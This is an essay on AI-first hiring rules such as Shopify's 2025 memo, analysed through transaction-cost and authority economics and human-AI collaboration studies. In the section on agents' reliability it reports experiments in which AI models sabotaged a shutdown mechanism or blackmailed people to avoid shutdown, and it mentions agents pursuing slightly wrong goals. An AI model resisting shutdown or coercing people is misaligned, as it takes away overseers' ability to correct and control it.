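# When companies choose AI agents before human hires: firm boundaries, oversight and human control

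## What it means to make AI the default worker

An AI-first hiring rule requires a company's managers to show that AI cannot do a piece of work before they can hire a person. Managers normally justify a new hire by arguing that there is too much work for the present staff. Under an AI-first rule, they must also argue that software could not do the extra work. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text.

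Economists have asked since the 1930s why companies hire people when they could buy each service as they need it. Their answers provide most of the vocabulary for thinking about companies that would rather add an AI agent than hire a person.

### The Shopify memo

A much-discussed rule of this kind comes from Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent a memo on AI to all staff in late March 2025 and posted it publicly in early April because, he wrote, it was already being leaked. Its one-sentence hiring rule requires a team that wants more people or a bigger budget to first show "why they cannot get what they want done using AI." Lütke also asked teams to consider what their area would look like "if autonomous AI agents were already part of the team."

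Lütke did not say who would judge the demonstration or by what standard, such as whether AI must do the work as well as a new colleague would, more cheaply, or just passably. A team has to show that AI cannot do the work, but the tools change every few months, so a sound case in the spring may be out of date by autumn. The rule also applies to executives, including Lütke.

In a press report, *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*, Nolan (2025) wrote that Shopify would make new hires only where employees could prove that AI was unable to do the work required. Lütke's own wording was slightly different, as he asked why the *team* could not get its results using AI. Read literally, this compares a larger team with the existing team using better tools. Five people who could do the work of six with the help of AI could not justify a sixth hire under Lütke's test, even if no AI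 system on the market could do the sixth job alone. His version therefore makes it harder for a manager to justify hiring, because AI only has to help the existing team do the extra work.

The memo also announced a change to staff reviews. "We will add AI usage questions to our performance and peer review questionnaire," Lütke wrote, explaining that many people give up after one disappointing prompt and that feedback from colleagues would help. Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees*, a trade report, called these "AI usage metrics", though Lütke had promised only questions. Even so, managers who argue that AI cannot do a job will be asked in their own reviews how well they use AI, which may make it uncomfortable to report honestly that they tried it and it didn't work. In *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI*, the consultancy Forrester advised other employers to use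 AI judiciously, whereas Lütke had asked his staff to use it reflexively.

Shopify was already limiting hiring before the memo. Computing reports that it cut 14% of its workforce in 2022 and 20% in 2023, and that headcount then fell slightly, from 8,300 to 8,100, by the end of 2024. In March 2025 the finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, told investors that the company could "keep headcount relatively flat." Lütke meanwhile wrote of a company growing by 20 to 40% a year. Together, these statements describe a plan to increase sales without increasing staff, and the rule did not order any dismissals. Because the company already expected headcount to stay roughly flat, a flat headcount after April 2025 would not by itself be evidence that the memo worked.

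### Tool, task and role

Lütke used "AI" for at least three arrangements, which people often conflate in public arguments about AI and jobs. When he listed AI as a "thought partner, deep researcher, critic, tutor, or pair programmer", he was describing a tool. A person does the work, asks the AI system questions, reads each answer and decides what to do next.

His remark that he had used agents to create a talk the previous summer comes closer to an agent completing a whole task. The person describes the result, the agent chooses and carries out the steps, and the person looks at what comes back. The question about agents on the team points to a different arrangement, in which an agent holds a role and receives work day after day without a new request each time. Some companies now use the term "AI employee" for an agent with a standing role in the organization, such as a title, assigned duties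 or a place on the organization chart.

People's remaining work differs in each case. Someone using a tool checks as they go, because they have to read each result before taking the next step. Once an agent completes whole tasks, verification (checking that finished work is correct and does what the company wanted) becomes a separate job that somebody must find time for afterwards. When an agent fills a role, a manager has to decide in advance which cases come back to a human. The company then needs oversight, which is verification plus the power to stop, correct or refuse the work. It also needs accountability, which means that some party must explain errors and be exposed to consequences that an agent cannot face, such as losing wages or a job.

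How well AI performs in one arrangement is weak evidence of how well it would perform in the others. If clerks work faster with an AI tool, that doesn't show that an agent could do a clerk's job, because the clerks were catching the tool's mistakes. An AI system that fails in the job may still be useful as a tool.

In the spring of 2025, Lütke could pose his question about autonomous agents as a thought experiment, but by late 2026 it has become a practical question. The strongest agents can often complete, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies can set many of them to work on the same project. To hold a role, however, an agent must also handle whatever comes up over months, including cases that nobody thought to describe to it.

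### A department with 1,000 invoices a day

An imaginary mid-sized manufacturer will serve as an example. Its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, handles 1,000 invoices a day. For each one, the department must confirm that the company ordered the goods, that they arrived and that the price matches the order. It must then charge the cost to the right budget and release the money.

Most invoices are routine, but occasionally a supplier has billed twice, half a delivery is missing, or a letter announcing a new bank account may come from a fraudster. The clerks are falling behind as business grows, and the department head wants to hire another clerk. The company has an AI-first hiring rule, so she must consider an AI agent first.

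She could give her current clerks a tool that reads invoices and fills in the forms. She could have an agent work through each day's batch overnight and leave the results for a clerk in the morning. Or she could give an agent the job itself, with its own list of suppliers and permission to pay bills up to a set amount. Only in the last case has she chosen an agent instead of a clerk, but under the rule as Lütke wrote it, any of the three would be a reason to refuse her the hire.

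### Why the company employs clerks in the first place

The department could also pay an outside bureau per invoice instead of using the clerk or the agent. Coase (1937) started from this kind of choice in *The Nature of the Firm*. Economists of his day held that prices move labour and materials to where they are most useful. Coase pointed out that inside a company, a workman moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, regardless of prices. He asked why anyone works under orders if prices coordinate production so well.

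Coase answered that using the market has costs. A buyer must find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now speak of transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, monitoring performance and enforcing the deal. If the head of accounts payable had to find and bargain with a checker for every invoice, she would make 1,000 small contracts a day. A single employment contract replaces them all, because the clerk agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for a wage.

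Directing work inside a company also has costs, which Coase used to explain why one giant firm does not run everything. As a company takes on more transactions, and more varied ones, its managers find each additional one harder to organize and use people and materials less well. The company tends to grow until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organize it. That point sets the boundary of the firm, which separates the work a company organizes under its own authority from the work it buys from others.

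Coase observed in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, helps a manager direct a distant branch and deal with a distant supplier. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. Similarly, an AI agent that supervises routine work would favour larger firms, while one that finds suppliers and negotiates with them would favour smaller ones. Coase's theory identifies the two costs, but predicting the net effect on firm size requires measuring them.

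There is an obvious objection to all this, which is that with enough ingenuity one can find a transaction cost to explain anything. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, quoted a fellow economist's complaint to that effect and set out to meet it by naming the features of a transaction that ought to make a difference. He chose three:

- **Asset specificity** is the degree to which one side has made lasting investments, in equipment or in knowledge, that would lose much of their value with any other partner.
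- **Uncertainty** is the difficulty of foreseeing what the parties will need to change later.
- **Frequency** is how often the transaction recurs, which matters because a special arrangement costs money to set up and only repeated use will pay for it.

Invoices recur constantly and are mostly predictable, though some are awkward. The specificity of the work varies by task. Reading a total off a printed page is a generic skill that many vendors can supply. Knowing that one supplier always bills freight separately, or that another sends duplicates whenever its system crashes, is valuable in this department but almost worthless outside it.

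In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that simple market contracts usually work well when assets are generic, but that the advantage shifts towards doing the work in-house as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other. Neither can then easily leave, so when circumstances change in ways their contract does not cover, each can hold out for a larger share of the gains from adjusting. This risk is small if any vendor could replace the agent tomorrow. It is greater if clerks have spent two years correcting what the agent knows about the company's suppliers, unless the company can take those corrections to another vendor.

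### The right to give orders

Coase had described employment as an agreement to obey within limits. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modeled this idea mathematically by contrasting employment with a sale. The parties to a sale agree on what one will deliver and what the other will pay, whereas an employee lets the employer choose the task within a range that Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". He derived the conditions under which both sides would rationally prefer employment to a sale, and the limits they would place on the employer's authority. Coase had already given the underlying intuition that a buyer of services often cannot tell in advance which of several things he will want done, while the person doing them may not much mind which it is.

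A new clerk might match invoices on Monday and telephone suppliers on Tuesday without a new contract. If her manager told her to drive a forklift, or to pay his private garage bill out of company funds, she could refuse. Employment is an incomplete contract, meaning that the parties have not settled what should happen in every situation, and these gaps make it useful.

An agent fits awkwardly into Simon's scheme. The company contracts with a vendor, and the vendor's terms, the agent's training and its account permissions take the place of an area of acceptance. An agent may well decline to pay the garage bill, but it would do so because of how people at the vendor or the company built and configured it, not because it had bargained over the limits of its job.

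If a contract has gaps, somebody must have the right to fill them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual control rights, which cover everything they did not list because listing it would cost too much. On their account, ownership consists of these residual control rights. The owner of a machine, for example, may use it in any way that no contract rules out.

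Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrated the point with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal but cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, the owner could have ordered the cleaner coal and replaced a manager who refused.

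Buying the mine gives its manager less reason to think of improvements. A manager who owns the business can carry out her own ideas and keep the gains. As an employee, she needs permission, and her new boss can claim part of the benefit. Grossman and Hart's rule is that one firm should buy another when control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than the loss of control lowers the productivity of the acquired firm's management.

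One gap in the theory, which Dessein noted in *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries*, is that its model has no headquarters and no managers giving directions, only a buyer and a seller who bargain. Hart accepted that Coase and Williamson had put authority over people at the centre of the firm, while he and Grossman had put control over non-human assets there. Coase's emphasis seems more natural for human clerks. It is less clearly so for AI agents, because an agent is a non-human asset that does a clerk's work, and the company using it often rents it from the party that keeps many of the residual rights.

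### Who really decides

The head of accounts payable may hold every right that a contract can give her and still not be the one who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less about the matter than he does, and their aims are not too far apart, her best course is to sign what he puts in front of her. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent", whether or not any AI is involved.)

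In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and both can raise their chances only through costly effort. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. On average his choice is worth α*B* to her, where α, a number above zero and no greater than one, measures how well their interests agree. If both are in the dark, nothing happens. Her expected gain is therefore

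*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort to learn.

Suppose an agent proposes what to do with each invoice and a supervisor must approve every proposal. With 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has just under 29 seconds for each. Assume that in this time she can form her own judgment in one case out of ten, and that the agent has the relevant facts in nine out of ten. She then decides 10% of the invoices from her own knowledge. Another 81% (0.9 × 0.9) go through because the agent proposed them and she had no grounds to object, and the remaining 9% wait. Before counting her effort, she obtains about 87% of the best possible result if α is 0.95, and about 59% if α is 0.6. She has full formal authority in both cases, and the two might look much alike to her.

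Aghion and Tirole argued that an overloaded superior can benefit an organization. A boss who cannot look into everything overrules her subordinates less often, which gives them more reason to take the initiative. In one version of the model, even the best-designed organization has overloaded superiors. This benefit may not carry over to AI. A human subordinate puts in less effort when he expects to be overruled, but there is no obvious reason for an agent to do so. The company might then lose control without gaining the extra initiative that made the loss worthwhile among people. On the other hand, career ambitions and a wish for easier work were among the reasons Aghion and Tirole expected a subordinate's choices to differ from his superior's. An agent has neither, so its α, the degree to which its interests match its superior's, could be higher than a clerk's. It could also be lower if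 the agent makes errors that no clerk would make or pursues something its designers did not intend.

People disagree about what the head of accounts payable should expect if she follows an AI-first hiring rule and chooses the agent. Some think the rule is efficient because it makes managers try a cheaper option before they commit to another salary. Others think human checking will limit how much work gets done, since agents can finish work faster than people can check it. A third group thinks companies that follow such rules will cause gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on, even if each replacement looked sensible to the manager who approved it.

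## The case for choosing AI before a new hire

Defenders of an AI-first hiring rule begin with how companies usually decide to hire. A department falls behind, and its head asks senior management for another employee, attaching a chart of the backlog. The chart shows too much work, but it doesn't show that another person is the best way to handle it. The head of accounts payable may ask for a clerk simply because her predecessor did. She has little reason to look for an alternative, since she gets the help and the company pays the salary.

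Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the online freelance marketplace Fiverr, which has about 1,000 employees, made this argument to his staff in the spring of 2025. *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told them recruiting should wait until the company had learned to get more out of its existing staff. Shopify's history gives the argument some support. Forrester notes that Shopify's sales grew by at least 21% a year while it was cutting staff. Those cuts came before the memo, so they are not evidence that AI did the work of the people who left, but they do show that a growing company can manage without adding staff in proportion.

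The rule's defenders also think that managers underestimate AI because they have barely used it. Lütke called using AI well "a skill that needs to be carefully learned by using it a lot." A manager who can always hire may never find out what an agent could do, and next year she will ask for another person without knowing any more. Making her try the agent first takes a few weeks and improves her later decisions. Forrester agreed that people learn AI on the job, but criticized Shopify for leaving them to teach themselves, because in its experience companies that rely on self-directed learning get worse results than those that also provide training.

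### Adding and removing capacity

Employment lets a company change a clerk's tasks from day to day, as Simon pointed out, but it makes changing the number of clerks slow and difficult. If the number of invoices doubles in December, the department can run more copies of an agent the same afternoon and stop them in January. Recruiting a clerk takes weeks. Letting her go requires notice and perhaps severance pay, and it is hard on her colleagues. When a company is unsure how much work it will have, or what AI will be able to do in a year, it has good reason to prefer agents because that choice is easier to reverse.

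Agents also have no wish to shirk. A clerk may wave through the last invoices on a Friday because she wants to go home, while an agent has no home to go to. The company can have software record every document the agent opened and every payment it approved, whereas few clerks write down why they passed an invoice. (Somebody still has to find the time to read the record.)

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to be careful with both claims. Developers train agents by rewarding certain behaviour, but a reward, like a contract, cannot cover every situation, so even the developers cannot be sure what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent could work tirelessly at slightly the wrong thing, such as clearing invoices quickly when the company wanted them checked. The paper also cites experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it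 down and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. The head of accounts payable can cancel an agent's access to the payment system much more easily than she can dismiss a clerk, but the experiments suggest she should make sure the agent cannot interfere with that control.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

A cautious manager might accept all of this and still want a clerk to approve whatever the agent proposes. The rule's defenders reply that the clerk may lower the quality of the work.

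Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical assisted worker ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. In a smaller set of 171 comparisons that also measured the AI system working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

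This is a demanding standard. In some experiments the person did better than the AI, so the figure does not show that AI alone usually beats the combination. The results also varied a great deal between experiments. Still, a person and an AI system working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Combinations did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

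### A fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first released in 2025) compares several ways of dividing work between people and AI. The researchers recruited Americans online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that a statement was true, could follow a link to a Google search, and then gave their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery. GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, had no internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

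In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers to work out which statements to leave to the AI system and which to people. They then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The table gives the second-stage results for four of them, with the accuracy of the AI system alone for comparison.

| Who decides | Correct |
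|---|---|
| People, without the AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

AI alone beat people with AI advice by one percentage point. In the first stage, people with AI advice were slightly ahead, 73.5% to 73.3%, so the fairest reading is a tie. A tie is enough for an employer to choose AI alone, because the people cost money and did not improve accuracy.

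People did improve accuracy on statements where the AI system was uncertain. When it put the odds of a statement being true at 50-50, it was no better than a coin toss, while participants were right 62% of the time. They lost this advantage when the AI estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and would have done better to follow it. Their main failing was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas eliminating their distrust of the AI system would have raised it by only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI system rated it as certainly true than when it put the odds at 50-50.

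Experts can instead give an AI's information too little weight relative to their own, as radiologists did in an earlier study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The remedy was similar, though. Each case was best assigned to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to both.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. With web search, full delegation to the model would get 86.4% of the statements right, against 83.0% for people who saw its estimates. Without web search, the figures would be 80.4% and 78.3%. The figures for people are predictions based on how participants responded to GPT-4o's estimates in 2024. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat full delegation by less than half a percentage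 point.

Judging a statement true or false is also a much narrower job than accounts payable. Moehring told Krass, in an interview published by MIT, that the disappointing results from human-AI collaboration involved AI systems that classify cases, not generative AI. Accounts payable includes classification, such as approving or rejecting an invoice, but it also includes other kinds of work, such as finding out with a supplier why half a delivery is missing.

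### Why good advice can do harm

It may seem odd that accurate advice could lead to worse decisions, since a person can always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how it happens. They write *v*(*H*) for the value of what the person knows and *v*(*A*, *H*) for the value of combining it perfectly with what the AI system reports. The most that the advice can add is

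*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*),

which is never negative. People who combine the two badly lose some of this value, however, and if they lose more than the advice could add, they would have done better without it.

People often make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a clerk receives a letter announcing a supplier's new bank account and initially thinks it equally likely to be genuine or forged. After reading it, she judges it four times as likely to be genuine as forged, a probability of 80%. The AI agent reads the same letter and also reports 80%. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, and may pay without telephoning the supplier, even though she has no more evidence than before.

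The damage depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI system's. In the model of Amin and colleagues, if the two know mostly the same things, the person should decide alone while AI is weak and hand over completely once it is strong, and at no stage should they work together. If they know different things, working together is best for a time. In either case, AI alone eventually performs best, provided that AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. People could get better at using it if companies train their reviewers. A clerk who telephones the supplier is also more useful than one who rereads the agent's documents, because she brings in information that the agent lacks.

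### Who should decide last

A company that uses both AI and people has to choose whose decision is final. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) considers a chain of decision-makers who each correct some of the errors they receive and introduce some of their own. Its rule is to give the last decision to whoever has the highest ratio of error correction to new errors.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices carry a wrong decision. The clerk corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and spoils 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 30. The agent corrects only 50% but spoils just 0.5%, a ratio of 100. If the agent goes first and the clerk decides last, about 41 errors remain at the end of the day. If they swap places, about 34 remain. With *c* for the share of errors corrected and *n* for the share of good decisions spoiled, putting the agent last is better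 whenever

*c*(agent) / *n*(agent) > *c*(clerk) / *n*(clerk),

however many errors there were to begin with.

In the better order, the clerk removes 42 errors and the agent removes 24. *Optimal Integration* explains that the last decision-maker need not be the one who removes the most errors, because nobody checks the work afterwards to fix any new errors the last one makes.

The same arithmetic shows that when the agent improves, a reviewer can start to add more errors than she removes, even if she works as well as before. If a better agent passes on only 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 and the clerk still decides last, she corrects 12 of them but wrongly changes about 20 of the 980 good ones, so the total number of errors rises to about 28. Her review helps only if more than about 32 of the 1,000 decisions that reach her are wrong. Zhong expects generative AI to take the final decision more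 often for reasons of this kind, but warns that it can hallucinate, or confidently make things up. If the first agent invented reasons to change 2% of sound decisions, its ratio would drop to 25 and the clerk should decide last again.

This is not yet an argument against hiring the clerk. About 55 errors would remain with the first agent working alone, compared with 34 when she goes first. The calculation treats all errors alike, although sending a large payment to a fraudster is much worse than paying for stationery a week late. It also assumes that the clerk and the agent make mistakes independently, but a forged letter good enough to fool the agent may well fool the clerk too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) makes the related point that human and AI judgments can cancel out each other's errors when those errors are uncorrelated.

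AI can also make poor final decisions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues that a human and a machine together can outperform each alone only if most of their disagreements are settled in favour of whichever is right. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested a similar arrangement without people. Language models saw a specialist tool's diagnosis of an industrial fault, then made the final diagnosis themselves. In 394 cases, the tool disagreed with the models' unaided answer and one of the two was right. The tool was right in 295 of these, but the models failed to adopt its answer in 140 of those 295. Their final answers were right in 239 of the 394 cases, whereas accepting the tool's answer every time would have given 295. Before a company gives an agent the final decision, it should therefore measure how often the agent settles disagreements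 correctly on the company's own invoices, and do the same for its clerks.

### Proving that AI cannot do the job

The main objection to the rule is that no manager can satisfy it. As Forrester put it, "You can't prove a negative." The head of accounts payable can show that three products failed on her invoices, but not that every other product, or a better set of instructions, would also fail.

A defender can reply that the company can estimate how likely a person is to do better than AI and set a threshold for hiring, rather than require certainty. Suppose managers submit 100 staffing requests, with this probability spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a neutral rule, the company hires when the probability exceeds 0.5, which gives 50 hires. Under a strict rule, it hires only when the probability exceeds 0.8, which gives 20. The strict rule therefore sends 30 posts to AI even though a person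 would probably have done better. The average probability for those posts is 0.65, so the company can expect to be wrong about 19 or 20 of them.

The strict rule leads to more mistakes than the neutral rule. The neutral rule leads to 25 on average, half of them unnecessary hires and half wrong refusals. The strict rule leads to 34, of which 2 are unnecessary hires and 32 are wrong refusals. The strict rule makes sense only if an unnecessary hire is much worse than a wrong refusal.

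Let *H* be the cost of hiring someone when AI would have done at least as well, and *R* the cost of refusing when a person would have done better. If *p* is the probability that a person would do better, the company should hire when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*).

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives the same kind of formula for an algorithm that decides whether to hire. A threshold of 0.8 is right when an unnecessary hire costs four times as much as a wrong refusal. Requiring proof that a hire is necessary would set the threshold at 1, which is right only if wrong refusals cost nothing.

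A company that can easily reverse a refusal to hire may be justified in treating an unnecessary hire as four times as costly as a wrong refusal. Suppose an unnecessary hire costs four months of a clerk's pay (*H*), from recruitment to severance. A wrong refusal costs one month's pay (*R*) if the agent's failures show up quickly and the company then approves the hire. The refusal costs more if experienced clerks have left by then, because the company must replace them and has nobody to teach the new clerks which supplier bills freight separately. The table shows the expected cost of all 100 decisions, in months of pay, as *R* rises and *H* stays at four.

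| Cost of a wrong refusal | Neutral rule | Strict rule | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 62.5 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 4 months | 100 | 136 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 125 | 200 | 0.4 |

At six months, the company should hire even when AI is somewhat more likely to be the better choice.

If managers all overstate the probability that they need a person by 0.3, a rule that requires a stated probability of 0.8 actually requires 0.5, which favours neither people nor AI. This is probably the best defence of a strict rule in a company where managers ask for people by reflex. It weakens once managers learn to overstate by more, or once honest managers lose hires to those who exaggerate.

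The right threshold can also change within a single department. When accounts payable has ten experienced clerks, refusing to hire an eleventh is easy to reverse, because any of the ten could train someone hired later. After six of them have left and the company has refused to replace them, a mistake takes much longer to repair. A company that keeps the threshold at 0.8 throughout may be too strict in the departments where it has refused the most requests.

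## The case that human checking becomes the limit

An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a day can process 4,000 once the company pays for more computing power. The people who check its work cannot speed up so easily. Suppose the department has ten clerks and a careful check takes six minutes. In an eight-hour day they can check 800 invoices, which is 80% of 1,000 but only 20% of 4,000. The head of accounts payable must either limit the agent to the clerks' pace or pay bills that nobody has checked.

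In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that whole economies will face this choice. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) They expect that once agents can do most tasks cheaply, growth will depend on how much work people can verify. Their argument uses a mathematical model that they did not fit to data, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

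### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is what a company pays to have an agent do the task. Catalini and colleagues number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty for an agent, and in the simplest version of the model

cost to automate task *i* = *i* / *K*,

where *K* combines the available computing power with the knowledge that agents can draw on. Whenever *K* doubles, the cost of automating each task halves. The other cost is for checking the result:

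cost to verify task *i* = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*.

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t*(*i*) is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

Suppose a new clerk, with *S* set at 1, earns $40 an hour and takes six minutes to match an invoice with the order and the delivery record, so each check costs $4. A clerk with twice the experience takes three minutes, so her check costs $2 at the same wage and $6 at three times the wage. Catalini and colleagues think top experts' pay may rise faster than their speed, which would make their checks the most expensive.

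A company deciding whether to drop a supplier may need two years to learn whether it chose well. Someone remains answerable for the decision all that time, even when not checking it, and Catalini and colleagues count this exposure as part of the cost of verification. This makes long-term decisions look almost impossible to verify. But a manager can often find a flaw in the reasoning on the first day, so their formula probably overstates the cost of catching plainer mistakes.

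Computing power grows quickly, while wages, experience and the time it takes to discover a mistake change slowly. The cost of automating work should therefore fall much faster than the cost of checking it. Checking could even become more expensive if agents take over the junior work in which people gain experience.

### Four zones of work

In the model, a company automates a task when an agent costs less than the human wage. It checks the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on a check. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from accounts payable.

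| | The company can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices with orders | Runaway risk zone: deciding which suppliers can wait for their money, where damage may take years to show |
| **A person is cheaper** | Human artisan zone: searching the warehouse for a missing crate | Pure tacit zone: judging whether a troubled supplier will recover |

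In a hypothetical set of 100 equal-sized tasks, agents are cheaper at 70, people can afford to check 50, and 40 meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues call those 40 the verifiable share. The 30 tasks where agents are cheaper but people can't afford to check the work fall in the runaway risk zone. The 10 that people can afford to check but agents don't do more cheaply are in the artisan zone, and the 20 that meet neither condition are in the tacit zone.

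Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, the gap is 70 − 50, or 20 points. This understates the unchecked work, because it subtracts ten tasks that people can check but agents cannot yet do cheaply. They acknowledge this and note that the gap can be negative.

If agents now become cheaper at all 100 tasks while the cost of checking stays the same, people verify 50 tasks, up from 40, and leave 50 unchecked, up from 30. Beyond this point, only cheaper checking or a larger budget can increase the amount of verified work, not better agents.

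In the model, unchecked work by agents also adds nothing to useful output, even when it is correct. That assumption seems too strong. When an agent pays an invoice correctly, the supplier gets the same money whether or not a clerk checked the payment. If 98% of unchecked payments are correct, the department gets most of the benefit without checking. The case for checking depends on how much damage the other 2% do, and to whom.

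### Why a company may skip a worthwhile check

An agent can meet every target that a company measures and still fail to do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden weakness, which does no damage until something triggers it. If the losses then fall on customers, suppliers or the public, they are what economists call an externality, a cost that the decision-maker does not bear. In the model its size is

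(1 − τ)(1 − *v*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work that companies give to agents, *v* is the share of it that people verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agents' aims match what people want. The externality disappears if the match is perfect or if people verify everything. Otherwise it grows as companies deploy more agents.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. Suppose 2% of invoices contain an error, and a human check costs $4 and catches every error. Each missed error costs the company $50 and outsiders $250. For example, the company might spend an hour tracing a payment sent to the wrong account, while the unpaid supplier has to borrow to cover its wages. The company's expected loss per unchecked invoice is 0.02 × $50, or $1, so it saves $3 by skipping the check. But the expected loss to everyone is 0.02 × $300, or $6, so the check is worth making. Over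 1,000 invoices, skipping the checks saves the company $3,000 and costs outsiders $5,000 on average.

The company's choice changes if errors become more common or if it has to compensate more of the people it harms. With *e* for the error rate and λ for the share of outsiders' losses that the company bears, checking pays when

*e* × ($50 + λ × $250) > $4.

| Error rate | Company's own expected loss | Total expected loss | Share of outsiders' losses the company must bear before it checks |
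|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.50 | $3 | The check is not worth making |
| 2% | $1 | $6 | 60% |
| 4% | $2 | $12 | 20% |
| 8% | $4 | $24 | 0% |

If the company isn't liable for outsiders' losses, it checks invoices only when more than 8% contain errors, although checks are worthwhile from about 1.3% once those losses are counted. An agent with an error rate between those two can therefore do more harm than a less accurate agent whose work is checked. At an error rate of 10%, the company checks everything and outsiders lose nothing. If a new version of the agent cuts the rate to 7%, the company stops checking, because its own expected loss is now $3.50 per invoice, 50 cents less than the cost of a check. Outsiders then lose an expected $17.50 per invoice. Later improvements reduce that loss, but some of it remains until the agent makes no errors.

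Legal liability may not be enough to make the company check. If the law made the company responsible for all of the outsiders' losses but half of the injured suppliers never claimed, the company would pay for half of those losses on average, and at an error rate of 2% it would still skip the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend mandatory insurance and audit trails as well as strict liability, under which a company must pay even if nobody proves it was careless.

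The example, however, assumes a high catch rate. The clerk in the earlier calculation about who should decide last caught only 60% of wrong decisions. If she checked these invoices at that rate, each check would cost $4 and prevent $3.60 of expected loss, so it would not be worth making even when the company bears every loss. A checker has to catch more than two-thirds of the errors to justify the cost.

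### Workers face the same temptation

A clerk who checks an agent's work is in a similar position to the company, because she bears all the effort of checking but only part of the loss if an error gets through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. In the basic model, she has no bias and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

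Let *p* be her own chance of success, *a* the AI system's, and *f* the share of its errors that she catches. A task that she delegates turns out well with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*)*fp*.

Checking harder raises *f*, but each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. The checker weighs the chance of success against the effort and picks the option she prefers.

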